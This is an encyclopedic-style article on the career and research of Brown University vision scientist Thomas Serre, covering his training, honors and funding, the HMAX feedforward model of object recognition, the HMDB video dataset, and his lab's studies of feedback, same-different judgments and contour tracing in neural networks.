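# Thomas Serre: career and research at MIT, Brown University and the Toulouse AI institute ANITI

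## Education, posts and honors

Thomas Serre is a French vision scientist and a professor at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. He builds computer models of how the brain recognizes objects and scenes from light reaching the eye, and tests them against people, monkeys and image-recognition software. His work spans computational neuroscience and computer vision, and he has published in both for more than twenty years. Computational neuroscientists try to explain the brain by simulating what its circuits compute. Computer vision researchers try to get machines to make sense of images, whether or not the machines do it the way a brain does. According to his Brown University profile, *Thomas R Serre*, as of November 2026, his lab aims to develop one theory of visual processing that would account for human perception and also help engineers design machine vision.

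### Degrees and posts

Serre took a common French route into engineering, attending preparatory classes at the Lycée Pasteur in Neuilly, just outside Paris. These classes are usually two years of intensive mathematics and science, ending in competitive entrance examinations for the *grandes écoles*, France's selective professional schools. The dates differ between his published CVs. *C3-PO*, a Toulouse project document by VanRullen, Asher, Serre and colleagues, gives 1996 to 2000, while Brown University gives 1997 and calls the qualification a bachelor's degree. The 1997 date is more plausible, because the longer span would leave no time for the engineering school he finished in 2000. "Bachelor's degree" is probably a loose translation for American readers, since a lycée does not grant one.

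In 2000 he completed an engineering diploma at Télécom Bretagne, a telecommunications school in Brest, and a master's in signal processing at the Université de Rennes. His English-language biographies usually describe the diploma as a master's in electrical engineering and computer science. Signal processing is the mathematics of extracting information from noisy measurements, such as a voice from a crackling phone line.

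From there he went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Neurotree's *Thomas Serre, PhD*, an entry in a user-editable academic family tree, lists him as a doctoral student from 2001 to 2006 under Tomaso Poggio, who works on the theory of learning in brains and machines. He received his doctorate in neuroscience in 2006, with a thesis on a feedforward model of object recognition, and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research until 2010.

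That year he moved to Brown, where he held the Manning Assistant Professorship, a titled post for a junior faculty member, until 2013. Brown's profile does not list the years of his promotions to associate and full professor, but he was still an assistant professor in 2013 and was a full professor by 2023. In 2023 the university awarded him the Thomas J. Watson, Sr. Professorship of Science, an endowed chair supported by income from a donated fund.

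Since 2019 he has also held an international chair at the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI) while remaining at Brown. His work there concerns explaining vision models and bringing them closer to human perception. The CVs also differ on the chair's end date. VanRullen and colleagues list it as 2019 to 2023, while Brown University lists it as 2019 to the present. Most likely, his first term ended in 2023 and ANITI then renewed the chair.

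Serre is the Thomas J. Watson, Sr. Professor of Science, Professor of Cognitive and Psychological Sciences, and Professor of Computer Science at Brown. Older biographies, including Brown University's *Thomas Serre*, list the first of these departments under its former name, Cognitive, Linguistic and Psychological Sciences. At Brown, he has also been faculty director of the Center for Computation and Visualization since 2018 and associate director of the Center for Computational Brain Science since 2020.

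In the CV that VanRullen and colleagues included, Serre counted 18 doctoral students and 14 postdoctoral researchers in his lab, past and current. He also listed about 17,000 citations and an h-index of 45, meaning that 45 of his papers had at least 45 citations each. His regular courses at Brown include one on deep learning "in brains, minds and machines" and one on computational methods for studying behavior. His early distinctions there included two for teaching: a place in the Sheridan Junior Faculty Teaching Fellows program in 2011–2012 and a course design award in 2012.

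### Honors

Serre received his first large national award, an Early Career award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in 2013. The award is a multi-year research grant for faculty who do not yet have tenure, and applicants must propose teaching as well as research. Serre Lab gives the grant number as IIS-1252951. The prefix refers to the NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, so the money came from the computing side of the foundation, although the lab described the subject as the brain mechanisms of recognition.

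The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, gave Serre its Young Faculty Award in 2014. According to DARPA's *Young Faculty Award*, the program aims to introduce junior academics to national security needs and, in the long term, to develop a generation of researchers who spend a significant part of their careers on those needs. Each winner works with a DARPA program manager as mentor. For the 2014 round, DARPA invited proposals in biology, computing, physics, engineering and manufacturing. The grant was worth up to $500,000 over two years, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Four professors awarded DARPA Director’s Fellowship* (2017), which covered four other Brown professors who received the follow-on award.

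That follow-on award is almost certainly what Serre's CV calls the "DARPA Director's Award" of 2016. DARPA (2013) introduced a Director's Fellowship to fund a third year of research for up to four recipients in a class. The Brown Daily Herald described it as going to the most exceptional performers among the Young Faculty winners, again with up to $500,000. A two-year grant that began in 2014 would have come up for a third year in 2016. Serre also served from 2015 to 2021 as a domain expert for MICrONS, a program in which the US intelligence community's research agency studied the wiring of the cortex to find better machine-learning methods. The Office of Naval Research is funding his project on brain-inspired models of visual reasoning with a grant of about $2.5 million from 2023 to 2028.

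His two best-known prizes are in computer vision, and both come from the Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence (PAMI) technical committee of the engineering society IEEE. One of them, the Helmholtz Prize, goes to papers from the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) that have had a significant impact over the following ten years. "HMDB: A large video database for human motion recognition", by Hilde Kuehne, Hueihan Jhuang, Estibaliz Garrote, Poggio and Serre, was one of three winning papers for 2021 (IEEE PAMI Technical Committee, *ICCV Helmholtz Prize*, 2022). HMDB is a collection of short film and web clips of people doing things such as waving or riding a bicycle, which researchers use to train and compare programs that recognize actions.

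The committee names the five authors without singling out a leader, but MIT and Brown each emphasize their own researcher. CBMM's *Tomaso Poggio and team presented with ICCV Helmholtz Prize* (2022), a notice from Poggio's research center at MIT, credits the prize to Poggio "and team", and Brown's profile credits it to Serre "with his team". The MIT notice reported more than 1,400 citations of the paper in August 2022, and Serre Lab's *HMDB51* reported 5,336 on Google Scholar in November 2025. Both figures show that the paper has been widely used, but they probably come from different indexes, so the gap between them is a poor measure of growth.

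In 2022 Serre shared the Mark Everingham Prize for the same video collection, listed under its fuller name, HMDB51. The prize is for "a selfless contribution of significant benefit" to other researchers in the field, such as a public dataset, free software or a well-run competition, according to IEEE PAMI Technical Committee's *PAMI Mark Everingham Prize* (2022). The judges consider how many people benefited, how much effort the work took, whether it met needs that others had overlooked and how long it is likely to remain useful. The recipients get a plaque and $3,000. The committee honored the five-member HMDB51 team jointly with K. Soomro, A. Zamir and Mubarak Shah, who made UCF101, a similar dataset from the University of Central Florida, "for pioneering human action recognition datasets". UCF101 is larger, with 13,320 videos of 101 kinds of action, according to University of Central Florida's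 *UCF Computer Vision Team Receives Prestigious Computer Vision Award for Action Recognition*. Earlier winners include the teams behind ImageNet, the image collection on which much of modern computer vision was built, and OpenCV, a free software library.

Both PAMI prizes reward one piece of work, a shared research tool, rather than the models of the brain that take up most of Serre's career. The award that does cite those models is Brown's Mid-Career Research Achievement Award, which he received in 2024. Colleagues make the nominations. The university offers the award every second year, alternating with one for distinguished careers, according to Brown University's *Announcing the 2026 Research Achievement Awards* (2026). It came with a $5,000 research stipend, according to Brown University's *Research Achievement Awards* (2024). Serre was one of four mid-career winners that year, one for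 each broad area, and won in life sciences and public health. In *2024 Research Achievement Awardees*, Brown University credits him with connecting AI, neuroscience and cognitive science, with tools for interpreting AI models and with building up computational neuroscience at Brown. It also says that his neural network model of vision "contributed to the AI revolution of the last decade". Brown is praising its own professor here, and I think the claim is at most partly right, because the networks that set off the boom in 2012 descend mainly from a separate line of engineering work.

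Also in 2024, he became a Fellow of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of machine-learning researchers that elects established scientists as fellows. ELLIS's *Thomas Serre* lists both ANITI and Brown as his affiliations. He is also an associate scientist at the ELLIS unit in Alicante, Spain. ELLIS Alicante's *Thomas Serre* lists joint papers from 2022 onward, most of them on making vision models understandable to people.

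Brown University lists three more distinctions for 2026, all smaller than the PAMI prizes or the Watson chair. IEEE made Serre a Senior Member, a grade that recognizes professional experience and accomplishment and that many engineers hold. He also received the Tan Chin Tuan Exchange Fellowship in Engineering from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and became a Thinking About Thinking Fellow.

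### Editorial work

Serre was deputy editor and neuroscience section editor of *PLOS Computational Biology*, a journal for computer models of living systems, from 2021 to 2026. He is now a senior editor of *Minds, Machines, and Brains* at MIT Press. VanRullen and colleagues also list him as an associate editor of the life-sciences journal *eLife* from 2019 and as the editor for the visual system in the *Encyclopedia of Computational Neuroscience* from 2017. His current Brown profile mentions neither role.

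Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, where the equivalent job is area chair. An area chair oversees the reviewers for a batch of submissions and recommends which papers to accept. Serre served as an area chair for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, as early as 2011. From 2021 to 2023 he filled the role every year at four of the largest: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and CVPR.

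### Terms from vision science

A few ideas recur throughout Serre's work.

The *ventral stream* is the chain of brain areas that lets people recognize objects, such as a coffee mug whichever way its handle points. It runs from primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, to inferotemporal cortex, low on the side of the brain. Cells early in the chain respond to simple features, such as an edge at a certain angle, and cells near the end respond to complex shapes, including faces.

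A cell's *receptive field* is the part of the visible scene that can change its activity. A small one is like the view of a newspaper through a drinking straw, which shows a stroke of a letter but not the whole word. Receptive fields grow along the ventral stream, so later cells can respond to whole objects where earlier cells respond only to parts of them.

*Feedforward* processing passes signals once from input to output, with no return connections. Recognizing a stop sign at a glance from a moving car may need little more than that. With *feedback and recurrence*, later stages send signals back to earlier ones, or units within a stage influence one another over time. This should help with tasks like following one cable through a tangle, because each bit of cable makes sense only in light of the bits before it. Serre's lab looks for tasks on which people succeed and feedforward programs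 fail, and uses the failures as clues to what feedback does in the brain.

A *deep neural network* is a many-layered program whose connection strengths are learned from data. The software that gathers all the pictures of one dog in a phone's photo album typically works this way. It learned from a very large number of examples with known answers, rather than from a programmer's rule for what the dog looks like. After each error in training, it adjusted its connections slightly to make that error less likely.

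## MIT, 2001 to 2010: a feedforward model of object recognition

### From face detection to neuroscience

Serre came to neuroscience from engineering. He had specialized in image processing as a student and spent his industry internships debugging base stations for mobile phones. In *Vision beyond ImageNet*, a summer-school talk, Serre (2025) traces his change of direction to a BBC documentary about MIT researchers who had connected a computer to neurons growing in a dish. He emailed several people in Poggio's lab, and a German postdoc there gave him a chance despite his "so-so grades". He arrived as an intern and published as much as he could because he saw no other way into the doctoral program.

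Serre first worked with Bernd Heisele on finding faces in photographs. Many detectors of the time compared the whole face with a learned pattern. They did poorly when the head turned, because turning shifts the eyes, nose and mouth relative to one another. *Categorization by Learning and Combining Object Parts* describes a detector that Heisele, Serre and colleagues built from 14 separate parts instead, including the eyes, the nostrils and the corners of the mouth. The program determined the extent of each part. It started with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels at a spot the researchers had picked, then widened the patch one pixel at a time in whichever direction most reduced an estimate of the error. It stopped when widening the patch further would raise the estimate.

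Each part had its own support vector machine, a classifier that separates two kinds of example with the widest possible gap between them. A fifteenth classifier combined their results. The team trained the system on 2,457 computer-rendered faces and 13,654 non-face images. They tested it on 1,834 photographs of faces at various angles and 24,464 non-faces that a faster detector had picked out from web images. The system clearly beat three classifiers that processed the whole face at once. Heisele, Serre and colleagues (2001), in *Component-Based Face Detection*, also found the part-based approach more robust when heads turned.

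For each part, the program kept only the highest score within a small search area, so a nose still counted if it was a few pixels from its usual place. Heisele and colleagues pointed out that a recent model of visual cortex used a similar operation. The model was HMAX, which Poggio and Maximilian Riesenhuber had published in 1999, and Serre soon began working on it. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning a Dictionary of Shape-Components in Visual Cortex* (2006), Serre thanks Poggio for "helping me transition from computer science to neuroscience". He also continued to work on faces. *A Component-based Framework for Face Detection and Identification* (Heisele, Serre and Poggio, 2006) covered identifying people as well as finding their faces.

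### What Serre added to HMAX

The design of HMAX is based on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1959 began publishing recordings from single cells in the primary visual cortex of cats. What they named simple cells respond to an edge at one angle in one place, while complex cells respond to such an edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells.

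Riesenhuber and Poggio repeated this pairing throughout their model of the ventral stream. Layers of S units (for "simple") combine features into more complicated ones, and layers of C units (for "complex") make the result less sensitive to position and size. They compared the top units with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys that had learned to recognize bent paperclips. The units tolerated changes in position, size and viewing angle about as well as the neurons did.

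The features in the middle of the 1999 model were designed by hand. Each S2 unit responded to a two-by-two arrangement of edges, and with four possible angles in each position there are only 256 such arrangements. Serre's main change was to learn these features from photographs of natural scenes. In a first learning phase, each unit in the middle layers stores the model's response to a different patch of an image. These stored responses form the "dictionary" of the thesis title. The images need no labels, and the same dictionary can later be used to recognize cars, faces or other objects. The full model has about 10 million units, and its final decision draws on about 6,000 features. Serre put the usual number of features at 10 to 100, both in other biological models and in the computer vision systems of the time. He believed that learning was a key reason the model could cope with complex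 images.

He also rebuilt the early layers. Riesenhuber and Poggio had chosen some of their settings to fit the paperclip experiments, whereas Serre took his settings for primary visual cortex only from recordings of that area. In his thesis he calls the model's continued fit to the paperclip neurons "even more remarkable" for this reason. This slightly overstates the result, because he adjusted a later layer, C3, so that the units above it would behave like those neurons. He also brought the model closer to anatomy by adding layers for brain areas that the 1999 version had merged, and routes that skip an area, as some connections in the monkey brain do.

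Poggio contributed to every part of the thesis, and Riesenhuber and Jennifer Louie to its early stages. Charles Cadieu and Minjoon Kouh helped compare the model with recordings from V4, an area midway along the ventral stream. Model units that learned only from photographs responded to pairs of bars much as V4 neurons did, and some also shared V4 neurons' preferences for particular curves and corners. These comparisons are better evidence for the learned features than the paperclip results, because nobody had designed the features to resemble V4.

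### How the model recognizes an object

For computer vision, Serre worked with Lior Wolf and Stanley Bileschi on a shortened version with four stages.

**S1** applies edge filters to every part of a gray image. There are 4 orientations and 16 scales, so 64 filters in all. The smallest is 7 pixels across, and each larger size adds two pixels. Each filter is a Gabor function, a small patch of stripes that fades toward its borders:

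F(u₁, u₂) = exp(−(û₁² + γ²û₂²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πû₁ / λ)

Here û₁ and û₂ are distances across and along the stripes, λ sets the spacing of the stripes, σ sets how quickly they fade, and γ sets how elongated the patch is. The output is high where the image contains an edge or bar of about the right angle and width.

**C1** takes local maxima. A C1 unit receives the outputs of S1 filters that share an orientation but differ slightly in position and size, and it passes on the largest:

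y = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

The smallest C1 units cover an 8-by-8 grid of positions and two filter sizes, and each outputs the strongest response it receives. If that response is 0.9, the output stays at 0.9 when the edge shifts by a pixel or two. Adding up the responses would also give some tolerance to movement, but many weak, irrelevant edges could then produce the same total as one clear edge.

**S2** compares each patch of C1 outputs with the stored prototypes from the learning phase:

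r = exp(−β‖X − P‖²)

X is the list of C1 outputs in the patch and P is the list stored in the prototype. ‖X − P‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. A perfect match gives a distance of 0 and a response of 1. The response falls toward 0 as the patch becomes less like the prototype, and a larger β makes it fall faster. In the thesis, the same formula has 1/(2σ²) in place of β.

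**C2** keeps the best match for each prototype anywhere in the image, at any scale, and discards the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prototype came from a bicycle wheel, that β is 1, and that the model compares the prototype with three places in a new photograph. At a wheel, the squared distance is 0.25, so the response is exp(−0.25), or 0.78. The squared distance is 2 at a round sign, which gives a response of 0.14, and 4 at a patch of hedge, which gives 0.02. C2 keeps the highest response, 0.78. If the bicycle moves to the other side of the picture, the 0.78 occurs at a different place in S2, but the C2 output does not change.

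The result is a list of numbers, one per prototype, which goes to an ordinary classifier. Only the classifier learns from labeled examples. The list omits positions, so it records that a wheel was present but not where it was relative to the handlebars. Large prototypes partly make up for this by storing several parts together. In the earlier face work, Heisele and colleagues had found that a detector that didn't use the positions of the parts did better than the whole-face systems but worse than a detector that did.

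To compare the model with the brain, Serre used a version with more S and C layers and a set of units that store views of whole objects. This version took about a minute to classify one image.

The exact form of the operations had little effect on accuracy, which hardly fell in preliminary tests when Serre replaced the maximum with an average. Good recognition scores therefore cannot show that the cortex takes maxima. The evidence that it does comes from recordings of cells. By 2004, other laboratories had found cells in V4 and in primary visual cortex that responded to two stimuli shown together roughly as they did to the stronger one alone.

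### Tests against machines and people

Serre, Wolf, Bileschi and Poggio published their main computer vision results in 2007 in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. One test used CalTech101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object, from airplanes to wrenches. With 15 training images per category, the four-stage model named the right category about 44% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. This was level with the best systems the paper cited, which was unusual for a model whose first stages copied measurements from monkey cortex. Serre suggested in his thesis that it may have been the first faithful model of visual cortex to compete with good engineered systems.

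The comparison with people used a different task, deciding whether a photograph contains an animal. Simon Thorpe, a French neuroscientist who later sat on Serre's thesis committee, had published an influential version of the task with colleagues in 1996. People do it well after a glimpse too short for an eye movement. The task therefore suited a feedforward model, which can be expected to match human vision only when feedback has no time to act.

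Serre and Aude Oliva, a vision scientist at MIT, ran the experiments for *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization* (Serre, Oliva and Poggio, 2007), and Serre analyzed the data. They showed 24 people 1,200 gray photographs, half of them with animals. Each photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 30 milliseconds and then a mask, a pattern of random noise, for 80 milliseconds. The mask interrupts the brain's processing of the photograph. The team estimated that feedback would start to contribute substantially once the mask came 40 to 60 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. Their delay was 50 milliseconds, so the mask probably blocked most of the feedback but may not have blocked all of it.

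The team trained the model on a random half of the photographs, had it classify the other half, and repeated this 20 times with different halves. People were right 80% of the time and the model 82%, though nobody had adjusted the model to fit the human answers.

Serre and colleagues also compared the answers image by image, because the model and people could score equally well while making different mistakes. For each photograph, they measured the share of people who answered "animal" and the share of the model's runs that did. The correlation was 0.84 for animals that filled the frame, 0.71 for both close-ups of heads and animals at medium distance, and 0.60 for small or distant animals.

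Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the set mixed photographs with and without animals, and any two observers who are both right four times out of five will tend to give the same answers. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of a shared strategy than they look. People and the model disagreed sharply on some photographs. In one case, 71% of people spotted the animal, but the model classified the picture as containing an animal in only 10% of its runs. Serre and his co-authors attributed part of the discrepancy to the small training set of 600 images.

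A second group of 14 people saw the photographs upright, on their side and upside down. Rotation affected people and the model in similar ways. This is a useful check because the model had learned only from upright pictures.

The team tested a third group, of 21 people, with different delays before the mask. The model matched people's rate of detecting animals when the mask came 50 to 80 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. People did better than the model when there was no mask, which was the only condition longer than 80 milliseconds. Their advantage was small, since their accuracy at 50 milliseconds was only about 5% below their accuracy without a mask. The team left open whether feedback explained the difference.

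The model had a clearer weakness with clutter, doing markedly worse when the animal was small and the background busy. With Dirk Walther and Christof Koch of Caltech, Serre tried adding a "spotlight" of attention, in which feedback signals from higher areas limit processing to the region around the animal. In preliminary results, this significantly improved performance on distant animals. He also worked with Koch and Gabriel Kreiman to propose other roles for feedback, including one in mental imagery, and feedback became his main subject at Brown.

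### How deep networks overtook the model

Deep neural networks far outperformed the model on recognition benchmarks after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge. In this contest, programs sort photographs into a thousand categories after training on about a million labeled examples. In his 2025 talk, Serre called AlexNet "pretty much an HMAX model that is just a little bit wider" and trained by backpropagation, which works backward from each error at the output to adjust the connections in every layer. In Serre's model, errors changed only the final stages. The middle layers kept whatever patches they had stored, including those that didn't help tell objects apart.

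AlexNet and HMAX both follow the Neocognitron, a layered model that Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. Yann LeCun's group began training similar networks by backpropagation in 1989. According to *What are the computations underlying primate vs. machine vision?*, a recorded CBMM lecture, networks trained to categorize images fit neural data much better than older models do.

Serre discussed this period on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 065 Thomas Serre*, 2020). The episode is mostly about recurrence, but it also covers his work on HMAX and his dealings with deep-learning researchers while they were developing convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. In the 2025 talk he described the years just before deep learning took off as "kind of a golden age for computational neuroscience", because models could then connect recordings from monkey neurons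 with human behavior.

He also reported that machines had improved since then. His group tested about 350 networks on a cleaned-up portion of ImageNet. About 30% scored within the human range and 4% beat every person tested, which he said he had never expected to see in his lifetime. But he warned that two systems can be equally accurate and still use different visual strategies, a caution that also applies to his own 2007 result.

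### From still images to movement

HMAX described only the ventral stream. A separate chain of areas, the dorsal stream, handles motion. Rodrigo Sigala and Martin Giese had helped Serre extend the model to motion for his thesis, and Hueihan Jhuang, a doctoral student of Poggio's, turned the idea into a working system for video.

"A Biologically Inspired System for Action Recognition" (Jhuang, Serre, Wolf and Poggio, 2007) extended the model to video. It replaced the edge filters of S1 with filters for direction of motion, and the later stages stored and matched patches of movement instead of shape. On KTH, a standard set of videos of 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving and clapping, the system classified the action correctly about 92% of the time.

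The group then applied the method to laboratory mice. Researchers who study the effects of genes or drugs on behavior often had to watch hours of video and write down what each animal was doing. In "Automated home-cage behavioural phenotyping of mice" (2010), Jhuang, Serre and colleagues, including the biologist Andrew Steele, described software that labels each video frame with one of eight behaviors, such as eating, grooming or rearing up. It combines the motion features with measurements of the animal's position and speed. The software was about as consistent as people. It agreed with human labels on about 77% of frames, compared with about 72% for a second group of people and about 61% for a commercial program. It probably scored higher than the second group partly because it was trained on labels from the first.

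HMDB, the video collection that later won two PAMI prizes, was published in 2011, after Serre's move to Brown. Hilde Kuehne, then at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, was the lead author. By then, programs were nearly perfect at recognizing actions in sets like KTH, where actors perform a few actions against plain backgrounds. For HMDB, Kuehne, Jhuang, Serre and their colleagues gathered nearly 7,000 clips of 51 actions, with moving cameras and people partly out of view. The motion version of Serre's model was only about 23% accurate on them, slightly better than a leading engineered system at about 20%.

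## Brown University, from 2010: the role of feedback in vision

### The laboratory and its funding

Serre's laboratory spans cognitive science and computer science, and doctoral students can join it through either program or through neuroscience. It belongs to Brown's Carney Institute for Brain Science and to the institute's Center for Computational Brain Science, where Serre is associate director. The center brings together computational neuroscientists, who work in at least seven departments at Brown, including neurosurgery, biostatistics and applied mathematics, according to Serre Lab's *Understanding the neural computations supporting visual perception*.

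Serre is faculty director of the Center for Computation and Visualization, which gives researchers across the university shared supercomputers and staff who help them run their programs. His lab uses these machines because its experiments often involve training dozens of networks on millions of images.

Besides the Navy grant for models of visual reasoning, Brown University lists an NSF grant of about $1.2 million that Serre shares with Drew Linsley. It runs from 2024 to 2028 and funds work to bring deep networks closer to human vision. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is paying about $2 million from 2025 to 2030 for a computing cluster for brain science. In 2026, Serre also became the contact lead for a $3.7 million NIH program that trains postdoctoral researchers in computational psychiatry, the use of mathematical models to study mental illness.

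Some of the larger sums on his profile fund teams in which he is one of many members. The largest is $20 million for ARIA, a national research institute on AI assistants led by Ellie Pavlick, a Brown computer scientist who studies language models. Two NIH projects that began in 2026 concern self-injury and suicide risk, and one uses computer vision to detect that risk.

### Depth and rapid recognition

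In 2007 Serre's feedforward model matched people at spotting animals in briefly shown photographs. By 2016 deep networks were much more accurate, and some had 150 layers, compared with roughly ten processing stages in the ventral stream. *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (Eberhardt, Cader and Serre, 2016) tested whether the extra depth also made the networks better models of human vision.

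In the main experiment, 204 people recruited online judged 1,800 gray photographs. Each photograph appeared for 50 milliseconds, and people had half a second to answer "animal" or "not animal". For comparison, the team trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer in three networks. They measured the network's confidence by the distance between a photograph and the classifier's dividing line, then checked whether the photographs that produced high confidence were also the ones that most people got right.

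People were right 77.4% of the time. Accuracy rose steadily with depth in all three networks, reaching 95% in the top layer of VGG16, the best of them, and 97% after extra training on animals. But agreement with people rose until about the tenth layer of VGG16 and then fell. The top layers did better than people on snakes and camouflaged animals, and worse on easy pictures such as a cat facing the camera.

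People also improved when they had more time. In a separate group, accuracy rose from 74% with a half-second deadline to 84% with a full second. Eberhardt and colleagues suggested that the brain may gain depth by passing signals through the same stages repeatedly, whereas an engineer would add layers. The experiment did not test this hypothesis, and the longer deadline did not clearly shift the best match toward deeper layers.

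### Same or different

Features such as fur or legs can identify an animal, but no particular feature shows that two shapes are identical, because the shapes could be anything. Matthew Ricci, who studied the problem in Serre's lab with Junkyung Kim, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that sameness was "the simplest thing you can ask about an image" that does not depend on its features.

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks on each of 23 puzzles from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test. Each puzzle has a hidden rule, and the network has to learn from labeled examples which images obey it. The networks had two to six convolutional layers and were trained on a million images per puzzle. They learned many rules about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They did worse on rules about sameness, and on a few of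 these even the best network scored close to chance. One such rule required one shape to be the mirror image of the other. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, report that people in an earlier experiment learned this rule from about six examples on average.

The puzzles also differ in the number and layout of their shapes, so something other than the rule might have made some of them hard. Kim and colleagues therefore made images that worked for both kinds of question, each with two small square patterns of pixels on a blank background. In one task the network had to decide whether the patterns were identical, and in the other whether they lay side by side or one above the other. For each image size, the team trained a network from scratch ten times, with 20 million images each time.

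On the position task, accuracy soon approached 100% in every run at every size. On the sameness task, accuracy never rose above chance in more than half of the runs once the images were more than 60 pixels wide. Enlarging the patterns themselves did not hurt performance, although it greatly increased the number of possible patterns.

Kim and colleagues proposed that the networks had learned filters that subtract one part of the image from another, so that identical patterns cancel out. Each filter works for any pair of patterns, but only in one arrangement, so a bigger image needs many more filters. A network with such filters would have memorized arrangements without learning a general rule for sameness.

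In a further test, the team put each pattern in its own image, at its original position. Two copies of the network processed these images separately, and a final stage compared the results. The difficulty with larger images disappeared. Kim and colleagues concluded that the brain probably uses feedback, in the form of attention and grouping, to pick out objects before comparing them. Their experiment shows that separating the objects helps, but not that the brain uses feedback to do it, because the researchers separated the objects themselves and all later processing was feedforward.

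Later networks weakened the case that feedback is necessary. In 2019 another group's networks scored above 95% on four of the sameness puzzles, including the mirror-image one, according to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*. Some of these networks were ResNets, which are feedforward but much deeper than the ones Kim and colleagues had used. They had already been trained on ImageNet photographs, and the group trained them further on 400,000 images of the puzzles. The ResNet results disproved a broader claim, that feedforward networks cannot learn sameness at all. Other researchers had cited the 2018 work for that claim, according to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*.

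High scores do not prove that a network has learned the general rule, though. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found that accuracy fell when the low-level features of the images changed, as *SpatialSim* reports. But more recently, in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues got a vision transformer to judge sameness in kinds of image it had not been trained on. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and, in each layer, combines information from patches that may be far apart, but signals still go through the layers only once, without feedback. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that even convolutional networks can learn the relation if their training prepares them to pick up new tasks quickly.

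Serre and Pavlick then joined Tartaglini and others to find out how transformers do it. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) used two tasks. In the first, the network had to determine whether two objects matched in both shape and color. In the second, it had to determine whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, so two mismatched pairs counted as "same". Children under six struggle with the second task. The two best transformers, both first trained on very large image collections, scored at least 97% on both tasks.

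The early layers of these networks mostly combined patches belonging to the same object. Around the middle layers, the networks began combining information from different objects. When the team added one particular set of numbers to the fifth layer in the two-pair task, the network treated a matching pair as a mismatched one, whatever the objects looked like. This is good evidence that the network represented "same" and "different" separately from any particular shape or color. But the comparison failed when the team replaced the values for shape or color with random numbers.

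Transformers with no earlier training got about 77% on the first task and were at chance on the second. They reached 94% on the second only when the researchers added two training goals, one that kept shape and color apart and one that made the network process each object before comparing it with others. The 2018 paper's idea that objects need to be represented separately before they are related has held up well, but its idea that this takes feedback has not, at least for machines.

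### Tracing a contour

In Pathfinder, the lab's other main test, an image contains several dashed curves and two white circles, and the task is to say whether a single curve connects the circles. The design came from an experiment by Roos Houtkamp and Pieter Roelfsema, a Dutch neuroscientist, in which people needed more time to answer reliably when the ends of a curve were farther apart.

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, built a network layer for this problem, the hGRU. It imitates horizontal connections, which link cells within the same area of visual cortex. This makes it a model of recurrence within one stage, and it has no feedback from later stages. The lab had developed an earlier version to explain visual illusions. The new one learns its connections from data and works in repeated rounds:

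1. Ordinary filters respond to the image. Each unit's response, X, stays the same throughout.

2. Neighbors inhibit each unit. The layer adds up the activity of nearby units, each multiplied by a learned weight, within a window of 15 by 15 positions. Before the sum, a learned gate multiplies that activity by a number between 0 and 1, so it can weaken the activity but not strengthen it. The total, C₁, then reduces the unit's response:

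   H₁ = tanh(X − C₁(αH₂ + μ))

H₂ is the unit's activity from the previous round. The number μ sets the baseline strength of inhibition, and α makes inhibition depend on how active the unit already is. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

3. Neighbors excite each unit. The layer adds up the new H₁ values nearby, using the same weights, to get C₂, and computes a proposed activity:

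   H̃ = tanh(κH₁ + βC₂ + ωH₁C₂)

The learned numbers κ, β and ω set the strength of each term. Because the last term multiplies the unit's own activity by its neighbors' support, it matters most when both are strong.

4. A second gate, G, mixes the old activity with the proposed one:

   new H₂ = η((1 − G)H₂ + GH̃)

If the old activity is 0.2, the proposed activity is 0.8, G is 0.5 and the overall scale η is 1, then the new activity is 0.5.

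5. The next round starts from the new H₂.

In this way, a unit responding to one dash can strengthen units whose dashes continue the same line and weaken those whose dashes do not. In the next round, the strengthened units do the same for dashes farther along, so activity can spread along a whole curve even though each unit receives signals only from a small window. The learned weights fit this account, because they tended to be excitatory between units in line with each other and inhibitory between units at right angles, much like horizontal connections in the cortex.

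The team made a million images for each of three curve lengths. The hGRU needed four rounds for curves of 6 dashes, six rounds for 9 dashes and eight rounds for 14. With eight rounds, its accuracy was close to perfect and hardly dropped on the longest curves. Single-layer feedforward networks of about the same size solved only the shortest curves. A ResNet with 152 layers solved all three sets, but it had nearly 1,000 times as many adjustable connections as the hGRU. Another successful feedforward design, the U-Net, had more than 350 times as many and learned almost as quickly as the hGRU.

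The advantage of recurrence here is that the network needs fewer connections, because it reuses the same ones in every round. That claim has held up better than the one about sameness, because it never required feedforward networks to fail. Wider gaps between the dashes made contours harder to detect for both the hGRU and people, but this comparison is weaker because the human data came from just two participants in an older study.

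In 2026, Roelfsema and Serre published a short article on how vision binds an object's features together. With other researchers, they also wrote a 2026 paper that uses recurrent networks to explain how long people take to group parts of natural scenes.

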